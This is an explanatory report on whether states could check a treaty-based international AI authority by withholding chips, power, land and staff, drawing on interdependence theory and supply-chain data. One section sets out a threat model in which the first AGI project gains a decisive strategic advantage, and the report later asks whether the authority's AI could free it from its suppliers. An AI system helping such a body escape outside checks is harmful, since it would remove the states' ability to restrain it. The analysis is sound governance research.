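# Dependence of an International AI Authority on Member States for Chips, Energy and Territory

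## What would an international AI authority need from states?

An international AI authority would be a body, created by states through a treaty, that develops, owns or controls the most advanced artificial intelligence. No such body exists, but researchers have outlined several, often modeled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. The authority would begin without territory of its own. Its data centers would be located in some country, use that country's electricity and run on chips made in a handful of others, and its staff would be citizens of various countries. Each of these states could in principle stop supplying its part. Whether that gives states a lasting check on the authority depends first on what the authority would need, which varies a good deal with the job they give it.

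### A body that builds AI and a body that polices it

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an authority that builds AI itself. He describes this plan, called "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The paper was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Intelsat was an international project that set up the first global satellite communications network (Forethought, *The International AGI Project Series*, 2026). People use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely, but MacAskill reserves it for AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that humans do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than they can.

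The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whom MacAskill picks because making advanced chips depends on them. He leaves out Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, hoping to make it easier for China to join. Members would put in money and receive equity. They would also stop training the most advanced models outside the project, and any training run above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's individual arithmetic steps) would need the project's approval. The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of its computing power would be in the United States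 and half in other founding countries. MacAskill estimates that, on present trends, the largest single training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, wants nearly the opposite. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban building such a system until there is a known way to do it safely, which they think could take decades. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body under it would carry out inspections. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴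 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, states would have to gather every cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s into declared facilities and send the Technical Body a register of them. The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips would remain privately owned, and those in large data centers would not have to move.

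This inspectorate would need few resources: offices, cameras, sensors, people who can read training code, and a budget paid by the members of the Executive Council. It would test some models, but it would not need many data centers or the power stations to run them. It would depend mainly on states' permission and cooperation. States would have to let inspectors in, pass laws against forbidden training, set up domestic agencies to enforce those laws, and share what their intelligence services know. If a state expelled the inspectors, the Technical Body could no longer monitor AI activity there. Cutting the electricity to a data center would not harm the inspectorate, since the draft already requires operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify.

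The same power cut would stop work at an authority that builds AI. Such an authority would need most of what the inspectorate needs, because a ban on training elsewhere does little unless someone can check for violations. It would also need chips, sites, electricity, engineers and money.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies policing hardware on the grounds that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips pass through a few bottlenecks on their way to the user. Those bottlenecks make it feasible for an inspectorate to count the world's chips, but also for a few states to deny them to an authority that builds AI. Scher and colleagues mention the creation of a globally monitored AI development project among the conditions under which states might lift the restrictions, so an authority that started with inspections could later operate alongside, or become part of,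 one that builds AI.

### What it takes to train and run a model

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which takes less computation and much more human labor, though artificially generated data has begun to reduce that labor.

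Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes chips too. Every answer requires fresh computation, and "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, require more of it. An authority therefore could not return its chips after training a model. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models, including chips and the software and infrastructure around them. (The word can also mean a quantity of calculations, as in the FLOP thresholds above.) Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough compute can run the model, but the weights can't be used without compute.

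The compute sits in data centers, which the research group Epoch AI describes in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Chips have to exchange data very fast, so operators pack them tightly into racks. A standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 of the main processors. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes and about ten times what an ordinary data-center rack uses. Air cannot carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large chillers outside the building then expel it. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with backup generators (typically diesel) in case the main supply fails.

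These sites are enormous. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and Epoch AI estimates that building it takes $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and about two years. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The largest site operating in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle. Its computing hardware alone can draw an estimated 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*; the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. All of these facilities belong to private companies. It seems reasonable to infer that an authority with MacAskill's ambitions would need several sites of this size if it means to outspend those companies several times over.

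Finally, the authority would need people. The scarcest are those with the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Scher and colleagues guess that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them in the world.

Some of these inputs have to keep arriving. Others, once delivered, go on being useful whatever the supplier does next.

| Input | What the authority needs it for | If the supply stops |
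|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Every computation, and the cooling | Work stops once backup power runs out |
| Cooling water | Carrying heat away; some designs evaporate it and need a steady supply | Sites that rely on evaporation must slow down or shut |
| Staff | Research, post-training, repairs, security | Work degrades as people leave |
| Money | Wages, power bills, new construction | Depends on savings and revenue |
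| Chips | Training and running models | Installed chips keep working; growth and replacement end |
| Land and buildings | Housing the equipment | The building remains, but the host state can close it |
| Model weights and data | The product itself, and the material for the next one | Existing copies last indefinitely |

Of the supplies an authority would need, a data center can go the shortest time without electricity and the longest without new chips. It can't run without power, but it can run for years on the chips it already has. Epoch AI looked at how long chip designs remain in use for training the largest models. Five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward had already dropped out of such use. For these, the median time from a chip's release to the last known frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

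That number is counted from when a design goes on sale, so a buyer who comes late gets fewer years. It also reflects when developers moved on to something better, not when the chips broke. An authority with no competitors could presumably keep old chips in service for longer, but one with competitors might find them inadequate much sooner, because the compute used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. xAI trained its Grok 4 model on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI calculates that, on that trend, the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million. An authority that still had only 100,000 would then have 4 percent of what the frontier required, though it could still run everything it had already trained.

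Land doesn't fit neatly as either a stock or a flow. A finished site lasts for decades, but the authority needs continuing permission to use it from the host state, the state where it is located.

### Why anyone would want the authority to be dependent

For most organizations, dependence on suppliers is a nuisance. Here it might be a safeguard, and the reason lies in an argument by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), they contend that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in fact, without anybody having founded one. The argument goes like this:

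1. Suppose developers can solve alignment, that is, can make an AGI reliably pursue the aims they give it. Someone then has to choose the aims. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including wherever the written instructions are unclear or need changing. By default the project then controls its AGI systems and whatever systems it builds next.
2. AGI could do AI research, so progress might accelerate sharply, in what the field calls an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is large enough, superintelligence follows quickly.
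3. The project's abilities would then so far exceed everyone else's that it could automate almost the whole economy, raise an army at speed, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or prevent anyone else from building a rival system. Unless others checked it quickly, it would have what strategists of AI call a decisive strategic advantage: enough of a lead to dominate the world completely.
4. From that moment the project decides what happens next. It might hand power back, for instance by publishing the model weights. But that would be its own choice.

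On their account, how likely this is depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is the rate at which AI improves. Scale is how long the rapid improvement lasts, and so how capable the resulting systems become. Concentration is how far all this can happen without help from outside the project. The inputs in the table directly affect concentration. Outsiders have little to withhold except power and access to the sites if an intelligence explosion can run on chips already installed, but they have more bargaining power if it needs a continuing supply of new chips from their factories.

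Who runs the project also matters. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can monitor it and, if necessary, seize it. A government-led project has no higher authority over it. Other countries might still limit its power by threatening war, or by threatening to restrict essential components for making semiconductors, until the leading country gave them access to the model weights. MacAskill and Hadshar think this check is somewhat less likely to operate against a consortium of governments, because a consortium would have more military and economic power than one state and fewer potential adversaries, and it could include the whole semiconductor supply chain.

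MacAskill and Hadshar call the scenario speculative and their policy conclusions weakly held, and they allow that bottlenecks may hold AI back long enough for competitors to catch up. They say that nobody can currently rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated, but this does not show that one will occur. Scher and colleagues would reject the argument's first step, because they believe developers are not on course to solve alignment in time. If they are right, the governing board would not hold power, and a state that cut off the electricity would be trying to restrain the AI itself. Still, even a modest chance of accidentally founding an unaccountable world government is reason enough for treaty-makers to ask what could restrain the new body.

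MacAskill's two proposals are in tension. Outside suppliers are a check on a project that one country leads, but Intelsat for AGI would make several of the most important supplier countries founding members and shareholders, leaving fewer outsiders who could refuse to supply the project. Membership would change what these countries want and what they have promised, but the factories would still be in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and those governments could still physically stop shipments. The open question is whether member states could change the authority's decisions by threatening to withhold something it needs, and whether they would keep that leverage once the authority's own AI was good enough to help it do without them.

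## When does dependence give a supplier power?

The authority could depend on a state for something without giving that state any leverage. A hospital that buys all its bread from one bakery, for example, could switch to another within a week, so the bakery has little power over it. Since the 1940s, scholars of international relations have tried to work out which kinds of dependence give suppliers power. They were thinking about power over states, so their answers need some adjusting for an international authority.

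Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) opened the subject. Trade usually benefits both partners, so either could threaten to stop, but one often benefits more than the other. The economist Barry Eichengreen, who wrote about the book's revival in 2026, describes what Hirschman called the "influence effect": a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Leverage doesn't depend only on economic size. When David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data, they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025).

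### Sensitivity and vulnerability

The distinction that matters most for the authority is between sensitivity and vulnerability, which the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye draw in *Interdependence in World Politics* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1977. Sensitivity is how fast and how badly a change abroad hurts a country before it has altered its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has adapted as far as it can.

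Suppose two countries each import 35 percent of their oil. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, the second is more vulnerable to a price rise. For this reason, Keohane and Nye warn against inferring vulnerability from import figures. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, or aluminum ore, but this didn't show that bauxite exporters had power over it. That depended on how much time and money it would take to get a substitute.

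They also imagine three countries, A, B and C, facing the same increase in oil prices. A suffers the most at first, but it changes its policy and soon brings the cost down to almost nothing. B and C start with smaller losses but can't get rid of them. A supplier who judged by the first few months would threaten A, even though it would have more lasting power over B and C.

An AI authority would be extremely sensitive to a power cut. Its vulnerability would depend on whether it could bring in generators or move the work to another site. A halt in chip deliveries would take much longer to do harm, but could be the more serious threat if nobody else could make the chips.

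The side that would lose less if the relationship ended has the advantage in bargaining, but Keohane and Nye treat this only as a first approximation. Potential power has to be translated into results through negotiation, and "a lot is often lost in the translation". The weaker party may care more about the outcome and be more willing to suffer for it, as North Vietnam was when the United States tried to coerce it. A smaller government may also be more united than a large one whose agencies and industries want different things. The target may also fight back instead of conceding. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. An authority without an army couldn't do that, though it might become dangerous if its AI became powerful enough.

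### Hubs and the states that control them

Hirschman studied pairs of trading partners, as did Keohane and Nye in much of their writing on power. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) applied the argument to networks. The title is their term for coercion by states that control the central points of a network on which others rely.

A network, in this sense, is a set of nodes (banks, computers, firms) and the ties between them. Most nodes have few ties, but a handful, called hubs, have many, and much of the traffic has to pass through them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman give several reasons why economic networks tend to grow this way. Newcomers are more likely to connect to a node that already has many connections. Some services become more useful as more people use them. Those who run central nodes see more of the network's activity and learn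 from it, so others connect to them to share in the learning. Routing everything through one intermediary is also cheap. Once a hub has formed, a competitor can't displace it just by being better, because many users would have to switch at the same time.

In the early 1970s banks still sent each other payment instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. A New York bank that later became Citibank developed its own replacement. Its American and European rivals worried about becoming dependent on a competitor, so a group of them set up SWIFT, a cooperative messaging service with headquarters near Brussels. Nearly all banks came to depend on SWIFT instead, which served 22 countries in 1977 and more than 200 by 2016.

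A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. One is to read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. In 1992, SWIFT refused an anti-money-laundering body's request for its records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them, and SWIFT, which kept a copy at a data center in Virginia, complied.

The other is the chokepoint effect, in which the state shuts others out. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a provision that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. The European Union banned such services the next month, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Iran's foreign minister made reversing the disconnection a priority in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, and the eventual agreement reversed it.

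Being near a hub isn't sufficient. Farrell and Newman set two conditions:

1. The state must have jurisdiction over the hub, either physically or in law. Where the hubs are spread over several states, those states may have to act together.
2. It must have domestic institutions, meaning laws, agencies and norms, that allow it to use the hub for coercion.

They illustrate the second condition by comparing SWIFT with the internet. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of internet traffic between continents, and much of the world's data passes through the servers of a few American companies. The US government took full advantage of this for surveillance, and through a program called PRISM it could compel technology companies to produce records on foreigners. But it did not cut other countries off from the internet. In finance, it could enforce sanctions through the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets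 Control and laws passed after September 11. It had no comparable way to order internet companies to exclude people, because it had decided in the 1990s to let online business largely regulate itself.

The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of institutions. Farrell and Newman say that successive administrations thought an open internet was good for the United States, and a government that doesn't want to cut anyone off will behave the same way whatever its laws allow. American companies were also not entirely out of the government's reach, because informal pressure sometimes achieves what a government has no power to order. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021), a review of a later book on the theory, recounts how, under US pressure, payment firms stopped handling donations to the publisher WikiLeaks, it lost its web domain, and Amazon shut off its cloud storage.

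The condition still seems sound. To meet it, a country with a chip factory would need an export-control law that covers the factory's products and an agency able to enforce that law. A government without these would have to pass the law during a dispute, while the factory's owners lobbied against it.

### What counts as a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman argue that commodities with many suppliers and no special network for selling them, such as oil on international markets, are unlikely to be open to this kind of coercion. They also argue that the power may not last, because although networks resist change in the short to medium term, states stay in them only as long as staying harms them less than leaving would. When the United States shut the Chinese firm ZTE out of global supply chains in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

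The idea of weaponized interdependence has spread faster than the evidence for it. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), Drezner complains that public commentary now treats everything as weaponized. He finds few cases of states successfully weaponizing energy and transport networks. He suggests that potential users were wary of joining these networks because states were quite openly building them, whereas finance and the internet developed around private firms and nonprofits, which caused less alarm.

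Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, sets a stricter test in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026). He says a true chokepoint has three characteristics. One country, or a group of close allies, dominates the market. Buyers can't find substitutes in the short term. And the controlling side can do a lot of harm while suffering little itself.

A supplier dominates a market when it has something close to a monopoly. The dollar is used in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only 13 percent of global imports, so a country completely shut out of the US market could still sell almost everywhere else.

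Even a near-monopoly does not give a supplier power if others can enter the market quickly. In January 2020 the United States got about three-quarters of its medical masks from China. China then restricted exports to protect its own supply, and American shops ran out. Within a year, however, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the United States was very sensitive to the restrictions, because they caused shortages at first, but not very vulnerable, because it could soon make more masks itself.

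A country has less power over a dependent partner when using that power would also hurt its own people, as Canada's trade with the United States illustrates. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and can't quickly redirect its pipelines. But a 25 percent tariff on Canadian goods would have cost American households about $700 each, by one economist's estimate, and the Trump administration exempted most Canadian imports. By December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 percent.

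A supplier that uses a chokepoint also risks weakening it. The historian Harold James, whom Stuster quotes, says that overuse has replaced overextension as what brings down hegemons. Fishman describes a feedback loop in which each time the United States cuts somebody off, other countries take steps to protect themselves, including countries that weren't targeted. After the United States restricted Russian firms' access to its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. Fishman thinks China intends the system not as a replacement for the dollar but as insurance, which it could expand quickly if the United States ever cut it off.

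Stuster himself isn't convinced that using this power is what weakens it. He argues that a rising power would want alternatives anyway, because it could be excluded. He judges the evidence inconclusive, and notes that attempts to get around SWIFT have had limited success. After the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose for three years at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen. Fishman's explanation is that users saw those currencies as just as likely to become weapons, so they had no safer alternative. Suppliers therefore have reason to act together if they can, since a customer that has quarreled with one of them will otherwise turn to another.

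Drezner observes that the networks governments now use as weapons existed for years before governments understood they could be used that way, and that this ignorance helped attract users. An authority set up today would know from the start that others could cut it off. If Stuster is right, it would start looking for substitutes even if no member ever made a threat.

### A target that states created

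The theory concerns states that coerce other states, mostly through privately run hubs. The authority would not be a state, and some of the differences would make it weaker. A country under embargo can ration what it has, open mines, subsidize factories and appeal to patriotism. The authority would have no territory or population to fall back on, at least at the start, and could build a substitute for a lost supply only where a state let it.

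Other differences work in the authority's favor. Its owners would be states, so a member that threatened it would also be threatening the other members' investment. They might retaliate, and they might also supply the missing input themselves. Scholars of sanctions call a third party that props up the target a "black knight". Drezner thinks black knights matter less where the supplier controls a real hub, since a rival hub is very hard to build from nothing. They would matter a lot for inputs that many members could provide.

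The authority might become a hub itself. If much of the world came to rely on its AI for research, business or defense, a state that switched off one of its data centers could damage its own economy. The authority could also threaten to withhold services from that state, so both sides would have something to lose. This inference follows directly from Farrell and Newman's account of how hubs form.

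The closest precedent in their work is the pressure put on SWIFT itself. SWIFT is an international cooperative of banks based in Belgium, but it kept important records in Virginia and its members couldn't do without American finance. It didn't want to hand over its data or exclude customers, but it did both. In 2018 the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to sanction SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union opposed this, but SWIFT removed the main Iranian institutions anyway, citing the stability of the financial system. An international body can therefore yield to one powerful state even when the authorities where it is based urge the opposite. A treaty organization might be harder to coerce than SWIFT, since it might have legal immunities and governments on its board.

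Of the authority's inputs, advanced chips come closest to being a chokepoint in Fishman's sense. A few firms in a few countries dominate the market, and entering it takes years. The successive steps of production, from design to printing machines to fabrication, are also spread across several of those countries. If a product needs every step, a government that controls any one of them can stop production on its own. Farrell and Newman's point that states must coordinate applies where the hubs are alternatives to each other.

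Many governments could contribute to the authority's budget, so no single contributor would be a hub. But the authority would have to pay its staff and suppliers through banks that need access to dollars, so the United States could make those payments very difficult even if it contributed nothing to the budget.

Electricity, land and most staff are cases of ordinary bilateral dependence, in which the authority relies on one state although others could have supplied the same thing. Dozens of countries can generate power and offer a building site, so the authority can make them compete while it is still choosing. Once it has built a data center worth tens of billions of dollars, it can't move it, and the host state is effectively a monopoly supplier to that site.

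Keohane and Nye describe the same reversal in the oil industry. A foreign company signs a concession that lets it set output and prices, and seems to have more power than the host government. The arrangement is unstable because the government may be able to change the terms on its own and bear the consequences, and a company that presses its contractual advantage too far is likely to regret it. A host state could have much the same power over the authority. Bilateral dependence can thus hurt as much as a chokepoint while it lasts. The authority can protect itself from bilateral dependence by spreading its sites over several countries, but no amount of spreading helps if all the chips come from one place.

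### How much would a cutoff cost?

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. Let the replacement time be how long the authority would need to find or build a substitute for a lost input, and let the reserve be how long it could keep working on what it already holds. Then

**loss = monthly loss × (replacement time − reserve),**

or zero if the reserve lasts at least as long as the replacement takes. The monthly loss is whatever the authority forgoes in each month that it lacks the input. The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates for any actual facility.

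| | Chips | Grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | 60 months | 24 months |
| Reserve | 24 months | 3 days (0.1 month) |
| Months of loss | 36 | 23.9 |
| Loss begins | after two years | on the fourth day |

Losing chips would be about one and a half times as bad as losing power if a month without either did the same harm, but the harm probably differs. One state can cut the power only to sites on its own territory. If that state hosted half of the authority's computing, as the United States would under MacAskill's plan, the authority would lose about 12 months of its full output (half of 23.9). A chip embargo would eventually affect every site, and if the authority could do nothing useful after its reserve ran out, it would lose 36 months of full output, three times as much.

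But a chip cutoff would take two years to hurt the authority, and the authority can use that time. Each month it takes off the replacement time or adds to the reserve reduces the loss by one month. If it could get a substitute in 42 months instead of 60, and had a 36-month reserve instead of a 24-month one, it would lose 6 months instead of 36. It could also start building a substitute before any cutoff. If it were already 36 months into a 60-month factory project when deliveries stopped, its existing reserve would cover the remaining 24 months, and the supplier would have no leverage. China's standby payment system follows the same logic of building a substitute before a quarrel.

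The formula is crude in at least two ways. It assumes full operation until the reserve runs out and the full monthly loss after that, though in practice old chips would fail or fall behind gradually. It also treats the reserve as a fixed property of the equipment, though installed chips would stay adequate for a much shorter time if the authority had competitors. With a reserve of 6 months instead of 24, the loss in the chip example rises from 36 months to 54.

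### The cost to the supplier

A supplier's threat to cut off the authority can fail even if the authority's loss would be enormous, because the supplier might not carry it out. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if the supplier would gain more, by changing a decision or just by weakening the authority, than it would lose in sales, goodwill and access to the authority's AI, and from any retaliation by other members.

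Keohane and Nye's example is the grain trade of 1972–75. The United States and the Soviet Union were both sensitive to it, because Soviet purchases drove up American prices and the Soviet government feared shortages. If the sales had stopped, the United States could have stored the grain, benefited from lower prices at home or given more food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The United States could therefore use the trade in bargaining, at least as long as farmers and exporters didn't control the policy.

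Reserves weaken the supplier's position. Suppose that a state's chip firms would lose $1 billion a month in sales to the authority if the state cut off supply. With the 24-month reserve in the table, they would lose $24 billion before the authority lost anything. A far-sighted board would anticipate the later loss and might settle early, but only if it believed that the supplier would hold out that long. It might well doubt this of a government that faces an election before then. A host state that cuts off electricity also loses revenue from the first day, but the authority is affected on the fourth.

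A supplier loses much less by cutting off one buyer if it can go on selling to everyone else. In the war of 2026, according to Fishman, Iran hit a few ships in the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and missiles, so that other countries' tankers stayed away while those carrying Iranian oil sailed through. Analysts had assumed before the war that Iran wouldn't close the strait, because its own oil leaves that way. A chipmaking state with private customers waiting could similarly stop supplying the authority and sell the same chips to them. If the authority was the only buyer, perhaps because members had agreed to do their most advanced training through it, the state would lose much more by refusing to sell.

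A supplier's power also depends on how much it demands. The authority will give way only if a cutoff would harm it more than complying would. It might well release a safety report or change a voting rule to keep its chips, but it would hardly dissolve itself. Drezner finds that control of a hub makes states more likely to attempt coercion but doesn't guarantee that it works. For example, American financial sanctions won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela under the first Trump administration, though threats of sanctions did sway European allies.

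A supplier that expects no concession may still want to weaken the authority. Fishman points out that this requires cutting off supplies early, before the other side needs them most, whereas a supplier that wants to deter should encourage the other side's dependence and hold the threat in reserve. A member state worried about the authority's future conduct would have to choose between selling it more chips, which preserves the threat but lets the authority grow stronger, and stopping now, which slows the authority down but gives up the threat.

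## Which states could cut off the authority's chips, and how soon would it hurt?

No country makes advanced AI chips from start to finish. Typically an American company designs the chip, a Taiwanese company makes it using a Dutch machine with German mirrors, and a Korean company supplies the memory. Several governments could therefore interrupt the authority's supply, some of them alone. The authority would keep the chips it had already installed, so the damage would build up over years. Its severity would depend largely on whether others were still buying new chips.

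### From a design to a finished chip

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of the software engineers use to lay out a chip's billions of transistors. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but run from the United States. The companies that design AI chips are mostly American too. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and for more than 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. Google came second, and Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei had smaller shares, with Huawei at roughly 6 percent of the chips in 2025.

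Most of these companies own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, and for AI chips the foundry is nearly always TSMC. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5 percent of the foundry market for chips of all kinds, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at roughly 90 percent. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is also investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

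To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Inside each machine, a laser from the German company Trumpf hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Mirrors from Zeiss, another German company, focus the light, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML also relies on its American division, Cymer, for light-source technology. Recreating the laser alone would require identifying and assembling 457,329 different parts, Negele and colleagues report. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon invested billions of dollars in developing EUV machines and failed.

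A fast processor also needs fast memory, or it will spend much of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. In the second quarter of 2026 SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, after rounding, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Samsung had gained 12 points in three months, but mostly from SK hynix, so the shift made little difference to which government has jurisdiction.

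TSMC then joins the memory to the processor in a process called CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin piece of silicon. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, this kind of packaging was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, but by late 2025 the tightest constraint was probably HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value. The authority could get large quantities of chips only by buying from these four or by taking capacity away from them. Many other firms do more ordinary packaging. Zeng (2026) reports in *Foundry 2.0* that Taiwanese and Chinese companies have over 70 percent of the market for outsourced packaging and testing, but most of that work is unrelated to AI.

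Fabs use up very pure materials throughout this process. The best known are silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating in which the machine prints the pattern. The leading suppliers are Japanese companies such as Shin-Etsu, which makes both, and JSR.

The table shows which governments could halt each stage by giving orders to companies on their own territory.

| Stage | Who could stop it |
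|---|---|
| Design and design software | The United States alone, except for Huawei's chips |
| New EUV machines | The Netherlands, Germany or the United States, each alone |
| Fabrication | Taiwan alone, for nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States together; South Korea alone could remove about five-sixths |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan alone |
| Photoresist and wafers | Probably Japan alone, once the fabs had used up their stocks |

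### Aiming at one customer

Governments near the end of the supply chain can refuse a single buyer much more easily than those further up. The United States could forbid Nvidia to sell to the authority, and Taiwan could refuse to let the authority's chips leave the country. But if the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its machines to TSMC, all of TSMC's customers would eventually suffer, including phone makers that have nothing to do with the dispute. Japan and South Korea would have the same problem, since photoresist and memory go into chips that could end up anywhere. All three governments could require TSMC to stop supplying the authority as a condition of getting machines and materials, but they would then depend on TSMC and Taiwan's government to go along.

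The United States also claims control over foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology, software or equipment, under its Foreign Direct Product Rule. Negele and colleagues say the rule covers the vast majority of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, wherever they are made. The United States has also got allies to adopt similar export controls by offering them exemptions from the rule. On paper, it could therefore stop the authority's supply at every stage in the table, with Huawei's production as the main exception. That would depend on foreign companies obeying, and their own governments might order them not to. A company given conflicting orders would have to consider how long it could do without American parts and software.

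Europe has less leverage over the United States than the reverse. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes ASML as a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands, but ASML depends on Cymer and on its own American staff, which gives the United States a say in how that leverage is used. Negele and colleagues imagine Europe delaying deliveries to TSMC, or refusing to service its machines, in a dispute with the United States. They call this scenario a stylized extreme and note that it might violate the American rule.

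Taiwan has the most direct control over chip fabrication, but under MacAskill's plan it wouldn't be a founding member of the authority. It would have no vote on the board and no treaty obligation to keep supplying chips. Much of the power to restrain the authority by withholding chips would then belong to a state outside it. A war or blockade could also cut off the supply without anyone having decided to restrain the authority.

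Chinese chips could replace some of the authority's losses, but they couldn't sustain the growth it would have had with TSMC, because China's production is still small. According to Negele and colleagues, Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, whereas Chinese firms had imported around a million American ones the year before. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has no EUV machines, so it exposes each wafer several times on older ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or some 77,000 H100-equivalents.

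Some chips also get through embargoes. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. An authority with a few well-known sites, inspected by its own members, would presumably find smuggling harder than Chinese companies did. But any members that opposed the embargo could pass on chips they had bought for themselves.

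### Chips, machines and repairs

A government can withhold finished chips, chipmaking equipment, or the spare parts and servicing that keep existing machines working. Each kind of cutoff would begin to affect the authority at a different time.

If the government blocks finished chips at the border, the authority's growth stops at the first missed shipment. If it only bars TSMC from starting new chips, the authority would still receive roughly three months of deliveries from those already in production. Processing the wafers takes about two months and packaging another four to six weeks, according to Live in the Future, a technology site.

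A ban on new fab equipment would take much longer to affect the authority. TSMC could keep running the machines it had but could not expand. Even then the authority might not run short, because it could buy more chips each year by outbidding TSMC's other customers, such as phone makers. TrendForce reports that TSMC's most advanced established production lines were fully booked in mid-2026, and that stockpiling for new iPhones had supported its sales alongside demand for AI chips.

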